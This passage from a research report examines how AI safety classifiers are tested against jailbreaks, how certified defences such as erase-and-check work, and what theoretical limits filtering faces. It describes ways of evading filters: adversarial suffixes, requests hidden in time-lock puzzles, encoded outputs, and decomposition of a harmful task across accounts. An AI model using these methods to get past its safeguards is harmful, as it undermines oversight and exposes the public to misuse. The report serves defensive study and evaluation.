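MLCommons makes the trade-off differently, tuning its graders to avoid calling a harmful answer safe, which tends to produce more false alarms. The same model could therefore look more vulnerable in an MLCommons test than in a FAR.AI test, even if both used the same attacks.

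Neither grader checks whether the dangerous information is correct. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaks could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but more recently, Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in newer models. FAR.AI plans to test accuracy in later editions.

### What counts as universal?

Two testers can attack the same system, get the same answers and disagree about whether they found a universal jailbreak.

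| Tester | What makes a jailbreak universal |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI | It succeeds on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain |
| Sharma and colleagues | It reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of queries |
| Cunningham and colleagues | It works on a majority of target queries |
| UK AI Security Institute | It enables harmful processes that require many interactions with the model |

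Suppose an attack gets detailed answers to 60% of requests about chemical weapons. That is a majority, so the attack could count under Cunningham and colleagues' definition but not under FAR.AI's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes the institute's definition in terms of what a user can accomplish, so whether the attack counts would depend on whether the remaining 40% of requests included an essential step.

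The number of questions also matters. If a jailbreak counts as universal when it works on at least 75% of the questions, many more jailbreaks would qualify on a short test than on a long one. For example, an attack with an independent 60% chance of working on each question has about a 32% chance of working on at least six of eight questions, but less than a 1% chance of working on at least 54 of 72.

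FAR.AI's 75% is also much higher than an attacker's chance of getting a complete set of instructions. If an attacker asks once about each step of a ten-step process, and each question has an independent 75% chance of a useful answer, all ten answers will be useful only about 6% of the time.

### Proposals for a common standard

A company can currently choose the test, the definition and the attackers for its own safety report. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes seven recommendations for comparable tests in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Companies would use shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk and report false positives on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. These last two measures would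 cover the main gaps in FAR.AI's leaderboard.

GovAI's proposal would also require a separate assessment for each important way a company offers its model. One model may have strict classifiers in a public chatbot and weaker ones for approved researchers or on another company's platform, so a single robustness score could be wrong for many users. Companies would have to strengthen safeguards as the model becomes more able to help with biological weapons, and explain how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. To support legitimate science, the proposal recommends giving vetted researchers wider access with extra oversight.

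GovAI's recommendations focus on model-level safeguards. Its proposed framework would eventually add access controls and monitoring after release, and combine all the results into "safeguard levels" based on which kinds of attacker a system can withstand. These levels would be more useful to a regulator than a success rate, but someone would have to decide how many hours of failed attacks each level requires.

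Outside testers have also begun to set their own standards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It tests models in a form as close as possible to the one users will get, and also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. Comparing the two shows how much dangerous help the safeguards block, and so how much a successful jailbreak would release.

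### The dispute over disclosure

Even a good common test would miss jailbreaks that people find and never report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies make reporting needlessly hard. They aren't neutral, since Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. But many of their complaints are about published rules that anyone can check.

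OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

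Some secrecy makes sense because attackers can use a published jailbreak immediately, while a company may need weeks to train a new classifier. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme for a different reason. It considers such a programme the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did for known families of attack.

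The secrecy also makes bounty results hard to interpret. When a company announces that nobody earned its top reward, outsiders can't see how many people declined to sign the agreement, or how many reports the company judged not severe enough. Companies have an interest in strict grading, because a successful jailbreak embarrasses them. Gleave says one developer answered a serious finding with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. A shared severity scale could reduce such differences, and the Frontier Model Forum has proposed one (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

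Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can share their findings with other affected companies and publish them after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar rules for other dangerous subjects, with published grading criteria and a way to appeal.

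In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, warn every affected company at once, and give them a limited time to respond before the finder could publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took, which only the companies know today. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool will only work if AI companies respond to those reports.

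## Can a classifier be proved robust?

Researchers can prove that some classifiers resist every attack of a limited kind, such as adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Nobody has a proof that covers all the ways a person could reword a request, translate it or spread it over a conversation.

A proof of this kind is called a certificate. For an input $x$ and a stated set $S(x)$ of changed versions, it establishes that

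$$f(x') = f(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in S(x).$$

When red-teamers find no jailbreak, they have shown only that their own attacks failed. A certificate also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside $S(x)$. A certificate is stronger than a statistical bound from random trials, which limits how often failures occur but doesn't rule them out. But it covers only $S(x)$, and full robustness would require that set to include everything in $A(q)$, all the wordings of a harmful request $q$ that still get a useful answer.

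A certificate shows only that the decision won't change, not that it is right. A filter that allowed everything would have a certificate for every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a successful attack can have a certificate too, because small further changes may not undo the classifier's mistake. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy. For a content classifier, this is the share of harmful requests that it blocks and provably keeps blocking after any change in the set.

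The most direct way to get a certificate is to calculate how every allowed change would affect each layer of the network. In 2019, exact methods worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Approximate methods track a range of possible values, but the range widens at each layer and becomes too wide to be useful in a deep language model. Most work on large models therefore ignores the network's internals and relies on random noise.

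### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any image classifier into one with certificates. The new classifier adds separate random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common answer.

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the original classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat". The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker changes the picture by $\delta$, whose size $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noisy copies also shift by $\delta$, but their distribution still overlaps the original one, which limits how far the share labelled "cat" can fall.

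The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose "dog" region lies entirely in the direction of the attack, behind a straight boundary. For a share $p$ of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the picture. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. Moving the picture towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|$ leaves a "cat" share of

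$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that $\|\delta\|$ must be smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 90\%$, for example, $R$ is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

The defender doesn't know $p$ exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of $n$ copies and use a lower confidence bound. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, or roughly $1-6.9/n$ for large $n$. The table shows the resulting radius for $\sigma = 0.5$.

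| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 takes a hundred times as much computation but increases the radius by only about half. The radius $R$ is proportional to the noise level $\sigma$, so more noise increases it, but more noise also makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that correctly labelled about 67% of unattacked pictures. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy on unattacked pictures fell to 44%. These radii cover only small changes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows an attacker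 to turn one pixel from black to white, or to alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% each.

### Removing words instead of adding noise

Smoothing needs a different kind of noise for text because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this reason for randomly removing parts of a prompt instead. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) also use random deletion. If an attacker inserts three tokens, some of the randomly shortened copies will have lost all three, so those copies could also have come from the original text. Similar reasoning applies when the attacker deletes or replaces tokens. The certificate then covers every text within a certain edit distance of the original, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

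A safety filter can do without the majority vote. Attackers disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, but hardly anyone does the opposite, so the guarantee has to hold in only one direction. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used this to design a method called erase-and-check. Against an attacker who adds tokens to the end of a request, it works as follows:

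1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. It removes the last token and checks again, repeating this until it has removed $d$ tokens.
3. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful.

If someone adds up to $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A filter that recognises the original will therefore block the altered prompt too, whatever the added tokens are. With a majority vote, removing up to 20 tokens could protect against a suffix of at most 10 tokens.

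The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so measuring it doesn't require any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to classify prompts, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test, which by the rule of three implies a miss rate below about 2.5% on similar requests. Without erase-and-check, a gradient-based attack that added 12 tokens cut the same DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

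The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For three tokens scattered anywhere in a prompt that is 50 tokens long when it arrives, the filter must try removing every possible set of up to three:

$$1+50+\binom{50}{2}+\binom{50}{3}=20{,}876.$$

| What the attacker may add | Checks for a 50-token prompt |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 811 |
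| Up to 3 tokens, scattered anywhere | 20,876 |
| Up to 6 tokens, scattered anywhere | About 18 million |

On Kumar and colleagues' short test prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt to guard against two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to guard against six.

A cascade would reduce this computation but would usually lose the guarantee. If a lightweight first stage forwarded 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, running 21 checks on each forwarded exchange would average about 1.2 checks per exchange overall. But an added suffix might make the first stage miss a harmful prompt, and erase-and-check would then never run on it.

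More checks also mean more false positives, because a single alarm blocks the prompt. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks will block about 1% of harmless prompts, and 20,876 checks will block more than 99.99%. The real increase is smaller, because the shortened versions of a prompt are nearly identical and tend to get the same decision. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, so it learned to accept fragments. When guarding against 20-token suffixes, DistilBERT let through 98% of complete harmless prompts and Llama 2 let through 97%. Llama 2 wasn't trained on shortened prompts, and its accuracy fell faster when the attacker could insert tokens anywhere and the filter had to check more versions.

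Even a false-positive rate of 2% is 40 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its newest system. The harmless test prompts were also easy, such as a request to explain supply and demand. Biology students and security engineers would probably trigger many more false alarms.

Some of these false alarms are built into the guarantee. Suppose someone asks for a fake bank email and adds "so that I can train my staff to spot one". If the filter would block the first half on its own, erase-and-check must block the whole request, because an attacker could have added the same ending. A filter that uses context must sometimes allow a request because of added words, which the certificate rules out.

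### Certified filters since 2025

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified filters based on much larger models, including GPT-4o. One version hides each token with probability $\beta$ before the model scores the prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and averages the scores over many copies. If an attacker has replaced $d$ tokens, the chance that a copy hides all of them is $\beta^d$, and such a copy could equally have come from the original prompt. In the worst case, every other copy of the altered prompt scores zero. If the original's average score was $p$, the altered prompt's average must be at least

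$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, replacing a single token could lower the average from 1 to 0.1, so a filter that blocks at an average of 0.5 would get no certificate. To be certified against two replaced tokens at that threshold, the filter would have to hide at least 71% of the prompt and still classify the request as harmful almost every time.

Chen and colleagues instead lowered the threshold to 0.000046, so a prompt is blocked if about one in 22,000 of its copies gets the highest possible score. With $\beta = 0.1$, this allows certificates for up to four replaced tokens, because $0.1^4$ is above the threshold and $0.1^5$ is below it. A related version replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. With that version, the researchers certified the GPT-4o filter against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on 50 harmful requests, and a filter based on Llama-3-8B against 1.54.

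A certificate covering two tokens is close to the best possible for these short requests, because the researchers estimate that an attacker could replace an average of only 2.12 tokens before the request might stop being harmful. The method falls further short of the estimated limit on longer prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certificates for Llama-3-8B covered fewer than seven.

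A second result covers a more restricted attacker, who can't change the first ten tokens of a prompt. The filter adds padding after the request and applies noise to everything beyond those ten tokens. Llama-3-8B's average certificate rose to 6.41 replaced tokens. Neither result covers an attacker who inserts or deletes a token.

Each certificate required a million noisy copies and holds with 99% confidence. Running the filter would take a lot of computation even without calculating certificates. If each copy scored 0 or 1, the filter would need about 65,000 copies with no alarm to be 95% confident that a prompt's average score was below the threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a public benchmark and didn't measure the false-positive rate on a separate set. When they recalculated some results with a threshold of 0.1, the average certificate fell to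 zero.

Other guarantees depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the model's answers. Its original proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate declines gradually as more characters change, and offers a revised guarantee for attacks that fail with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. The revised assumption fits the tested attacks better, but a defender can't know $k$ or $\varepsilon$ for an unseen attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general, including defences for models whose weights are secret.

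Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoided noise altogether by checking only a classifier's final layer. That layer works like a linear probe, with a weight $w_i$ for each activation $x_i$ and a constant $b$. The researchers collected the activations for 10,000 toxic statements and drew a box around them, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each activation. The lowest score anywhere in the box is then easy to calculate:

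$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\,w_i u_i)+b.$$

If $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. None of the three classifiers passed this test, even with several smaller boxes in place of the single one. Another classifier might still pass. The failures are also less surprising than they sound, because the toxic statements used to draw the boxes included some that the classifiers already missed, and a box that contains a known miss cannot pass.

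The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the same activations and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lay above the threshold. They used a balanced threshold and a strict one, which was low enough to catch all 100 toxic statements in a separate test. The table compares this coverage with the share of 100 harmless test statements that each classifier blocked, a share calculated from the published accuracy figures.

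| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Harmless blocked | Coverage, strict threshold | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |

BERT reaches full coverage only by blocking more than half of the harmless statements. Llama's 80% coverage is hard to interpret. Its two thresholds are the same, and it caught all 100 toxic test statements, which would be almost impossible if it missed 20% of toxic statements. The bell curves probably describe its activations poorly.

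The calculation takes very little compute, but it leaves out most of the classifier. It doesn't show which texts produce activations inside a box, so an attacker might move a toxic statement's activations outside the box by rewording it. The study also covered only toxicity, and Kezins and colleagues note that the results provide no guarantee for other subjects, such as chemical or biological weapons.

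### Attacks outside the certificate

A translated request may share no tokens with the original, and a paraphrase can easily change ten. Neither is within two token replacements of the original, and removing words from the end of either won't recover the original. An attacker can also split a request over several messages that each look harmless. All of these can still get a useful answer, so they belong to $A(q)$ but not to any of the certified sets.

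*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources and written in fluent language, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts succeeded 13.33% of the time on average without a defence and 13.16% of the time with erase-and-check, whether the procedure erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. These results don't contradict the certificate, because the prompts weren't recognisable harmful requests with a short string attached.

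The effect of erase-and-check varied widely between models. It lowered the success rate from 56% to 43% on IBM's Granite and from 24% to 20% on Microsoft's Phi-4. On three models that had refused every prompt without it, the rate rose by 1 to 11 percentage points. A filter that can only add refusals shouldn't cause an increase, so some of these changes may come from randomness in the models' answers.

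The experiment may also have differed from the original procedure. Kumar and colleagues' rule blocks a prompt if even one shortened version is unsafe, but in 91 of the successful attacks every shortened version counted as unsafe. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that fluent attacks fall outside the guarantee than as a measure of how well erase-and-check handles them.

Pratap and colleagues also tested a guarantee for whole conversations. Their monitor adds up evidence of harm after each message and stops the conversation when the total gets too high. In theory, this rule detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, if the scores tend to rise once the attack begins. When attackers split a request over four messages, the scores often didn't rise, and the monitor flagged only about 12% of the successful jailbreaks. All six models gave harmful answers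 in some of these conversations, including the four that had refused all the single-message attacks.

Defenders of certificates answer that a partial guarantee is still useful. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which covers small numerical changes like those used on images, argues that any system where security matters must at least resist such changes, and that certificates end the cycle of broken and repaired defences. Erase-and-check does this for short suffixes. However much attackers improve their search, no suffix within the length limit will hide a request that the filter recognises without it.

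How much certified protection against suffixes helps depends on what else an attacker can do. An attacker who relies on an automated tool for finding suffixes would have to start again with a different kind of attack, but one who already rewrites requests in fluent prose would be unaffected. If the two methods worked equally well and took the same effort, removing one would barely affect an attacker who could use either. Certified protection is most useful when the attacks it removes take much less effort than those that remain.

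A certificate can make a system less safe if its operators rely on it too much. Cullen and colleagues worry that operators who hear "guaranteed" will leave out other protections. They also warn that attackers who can see the certified radius for each input learn where not to search, and recommend showing it only to trusted users. Chen and colleagues recommend using certificates alongside red-teaming, monitoring and limits on access, because their guarantees cover only the filter, not the whole system around a model.

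## Are there limits that no classifier can pass?

Yes, researchers have proved that some kinds of filter can't catch every harmful request, and that robust classifiers sometimes need more data or parameters than ordinary ones, or have to be less accurate. But each proof concerns the worst case and relies on stated assumptions that real systems often don't meet.

### Filters that run faster than the model

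In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that no filter that reads only the request and runs much faster than the language model it guards can protect every model. For any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which harmful requests can be written so that no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the harmless prompts. Because the filter has to let the harmless prompts through, it also lets the harmful requests through.

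The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can read after a set amount of computation, but not sooner. In a version from 1996, the solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $n$:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Nobody knows how to skip steps or split the work between processors. But whoever sets the puzzle knows the two primes that multiply to give $n$, which allows a shortcut. If $n$ has 2,048 binary digits and $t$ is a trillion, the setter needs a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a trillion.

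In the proof, the puzzle contains the harmful request. A language model picks its words partly at random, so Ball and colleagues generate a harmless-looking prompt using the puzzle in place of the random numbers. Only an algorithm that can run for about $t$ steps can distinguish the puzzle from random numbers. The protected model recovers the puzzle, solves it and answers the hidden request.

Ball and colleagues designed this model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem rules out a fast request filter that works for every possible model. They proved that a model like theirs can exist, but did not show that Claude or Gemini is one. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore stronger than the theorem supports.

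The theorem also covers only filters that are much faster than the model. In the revised version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), this usually means that if the model runs for $t$ steps, the filter is limited to about $t^{\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the model ran for a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps, but not one that ran for a tenth as long as the model. The revised paper nevertheless concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, which goes well beyond the theorem. Whether a filter can solve the puzzle also depends on how many steps it can run in sequence, not on its size. In principle, a small classifier could solve it if it ran for long enough, while a huge one that had to decide at once could not.

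In experiments, extra computation has helped filters only up to a point. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested filters with budgets of 1 to 64 queries. The rate of harmful answers fell as the budget rose to 16 queries, then levelled off above zero. The plateau may come from a weakness in those particular filters, so it doesn't prove that no filter could do better.

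Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that check the answer as well as the request, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The model locks the harmful content inside a harmless-looking answer, and someone unlocks it later with far more computation. The proof assumes that neither the model nor the filter can measure the harm directly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this assumption is necessary because an efficient way to compute the harm would itself be a filter.

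Weapons instructions are usually closer to the easy case, because a novice needs steps in plain language. In the proof about request filters, the model's final answer is also in plain language, so a classifier that checks answers could still catch it. The theorem doesn't cover linear probes either, because a probe reads the model's activations, and the hidden request has to appear somewhere in the computation once the model has unlocked it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, but nobody has proved that a probe would find the request.

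Reading a model's internals matters even more if someone has tampered with it. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a request filter more powerful than the model cannot recognise their messages in a feasible amount of time. This proof relies on a weaker and more widely accepted cryptographic assumption.

### How hard are the failures to find?

Attackers can write harmful requests with little effort for the model that Ball and colleagues constructed. The theorem doesn't establish that such requests exist for any other model, or how much work it would take to find them.

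*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies, without relying on cryptography, how hard it is to determine whether any prompt up to a fixed length makes a model reveal protected content. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Proving that none exists is just as hard in the worst case. These results apply to attackers as well as auditors, but a particular model may still be easy to attack.

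Some simple designs are easier to certify. Language models use attention to combine information from different tokens. Feng and Stiller found an efficient way to certify a restricted model in which attention covers only nearby tokens, except in a single final step that covers the whole prompt. Certification can become hard again when two layers each cover the whole prompt.

They also planted secrets in small models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases.

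### Judging what a text means

Some filtering problems can't be solved even with unlimited computing power. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with answers that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly decide whether any given program has a particular behaviour, such as deleting files. The only exceptions are behaviours that all programs have or that none have.

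If a filter could always tell whether a program deletes files, it could also be used to tell whether a program ever stops. We could take any program that never deletes files and add an instruction to delete a file when it finishes. The new program would delete a file only if the original one stops, so the filter's answer would also show whether the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether every program stops, so no such filter can exist.

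Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter could still catch every harmful program by blocking everything it can't prove safe, but it would also block many useful programs.

The second theorem covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the filter sees only the answer, that the model can apply any reversible code the user requests, and that a harmful text is still harmful in code if the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, the filter has to block everything or nothing, because for any harmless text and any harmful one, some code turns the harmful text into the harmless one. For example, the filter has no way to distinguish an ordinary soup recipe from a harmful message encoded as the same recipe.

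An exchange classifier doesn't meet the first assumption, because it also reads the request, where the code may be visible. Glukhov and colleagues say this theorem doesn't apply to such filters. Real models don't fully meet the second assumption either. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, disguising a request and its answer removed much of the model's scientific ability.

Filtering is also much easier when the forbidden content is a short list. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched answers for known secrets, such as passwords, let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. An encoded secret could in principle get past a search for exact text, so this result doesn't prove the filter is secure. Developers also can't list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

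### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A classifier can judge every exchange correctly and still let someone assemble something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a harmful text $w$ as a set of permitted pieces $e_1,\dots,e_n$ put together according to a structure $S$:

$$w = S(e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

A user can split a harmful request into pieces, ask for each piece in a separate conversation, and combine the answers outside the system. The classifier's input never shows how the pieces fit together, and blocking all of them would also block many ordinary requests.

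The argument assumes that the user knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Every harmful text consists of letters, for example, but someone who doesn't already know the text learns nothing from a model that provides letters. An expert who needs help with a few steps would therefore gain more from this method than a novice.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) assumes that the attacker needs the protected service because their own model can't complete the task alone, and that the service refuses the direct request. But the attacker's model can divide the task into requests that a classifier *should* allow if it evaluates each one separately. Judging single requests more accurately can't solve this problem. Tracking each user's requests may help, but the attacker may spread them over accounts that the company can't link.

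Existing guard models usually allow the individual pieces of a harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divided 253 harmful tasks into subtasks and showed each subtask separately to three recent guard models, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. Most of these labels were probably correct, because the researchers had designed the subtasks to be harmless on their own.

A monitor that reads a whole history still needs a way to identify dangerous combinations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that nobody can list all harmful intentions in advance. It also gives a monitor no credit for raising the alarm too early, since flagging every first message would stop every attack but also block every honest user.

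### Safety against usefulness

In later work, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much harmful knowledge an attacker gains from answers that look safe. They gave an attacking model multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, and recorded its confidence in the right answer before and after it questioned a larger model. If the confidence rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the leakage is

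$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea which answer is right.

Llama Guard 3 checked the questions sent to the larger model and the larger model's answers. The researchers compared harmless-looking subquestions with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps revising its prompt. Attacks usually involved six exchanges each.

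| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Exchanges flagged per attack (biology, chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Subquestions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Subquestions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

Subquestions leaked more information and triggered fewer flags in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. Each question tested a single piece of knowledge, so the results don't show how much the method would help with a long practical task.

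Glukhov and colleagues then asked how to guarantee a limit on leakage. If each answer leaks at most $\epsilon$ on average, and the answers don't reinforce one another, $k$ answers leak at most $k\epsilon$. One way to enforce the limit is to withhold answers at random. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 1 unit, and the company wants to limit an attacker to 0.5 units over ten answers. Each answer may then leak only 0.05 units on average, so the system must withhold 95% of answers. An honest user who asks the same kind of question loses 95% of the benefit.

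The researchers also proved a limit that applies to every method with this guarantee, not just to crude ones like random withholding. An honest user can learn much only if what they want to know differs from what an attacker wants to know. A chemistry student asking about soap may lose little, while a vaccine researcher with the same question as an attacker loses a lot. The guarantee is strict because it has to cover the most revealing question any attacker could ask, and a company that accepts a less strict one can answer more.

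### How many examples does robustness take?

A classifier may need much more training data to resist attacks than to handle ordinary inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem with two classes, where each input consists of $d$ measurements that follow bell curves around its class's average. The attacker can change every measurement by up to $\varepsilon$. The researchers set the noise so that one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. Accuracy under attack then takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method.

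Suppose a classifier separates two classes using 10,000 measurements, each with an average of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 6. A simple classifier trained on one example is about 99.7% accurate. That example gives a poor estimate of how each measurement differs between the classes, but the errors mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.25 can exploit all the errors at once, cutting accuracy to about 28%. Training on the average of five examples raises accuracy under attack to about 99%. In the setting of the theorem, a classifier with 100 times as many measurements would need about ten times as many examples to stay accurate under attack.

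The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied measurements that are always 1 or −1. Rounding each altered measurement to the nearer value undoes a small attack, so robustness needs hardly any extra examples. But the gap was large for real pictures in CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, a network correctly classified nearly all of its training pictures under attack, but only 47% of new ones, compared with 87% of new pictures that were unaltered.

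The extra examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts, one measuring accuracy and the other measuring whether the decision stays the same when the input changes. Developers can train for the second part without knowing the right decision. This could help companies that have plenty of unlabelled traffic but few labelled attacks. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that in some settings more data reduces a robust model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

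### When accuracy and robustness conflict

More data can't always help, because the most accurate classifier may depend on clues that an attacker can change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a problem with one strong clue and many weak ones.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and a classifier can use one strong clue and 10,000 independent weak ones. The strong clue is 1 or −1 and points to the right decision 95% of the time. The weak clues average 0.03 for harmful requests and −0.03 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can reverse the weak clues' averages, and the classifier is then right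 only 0.13% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong clue.

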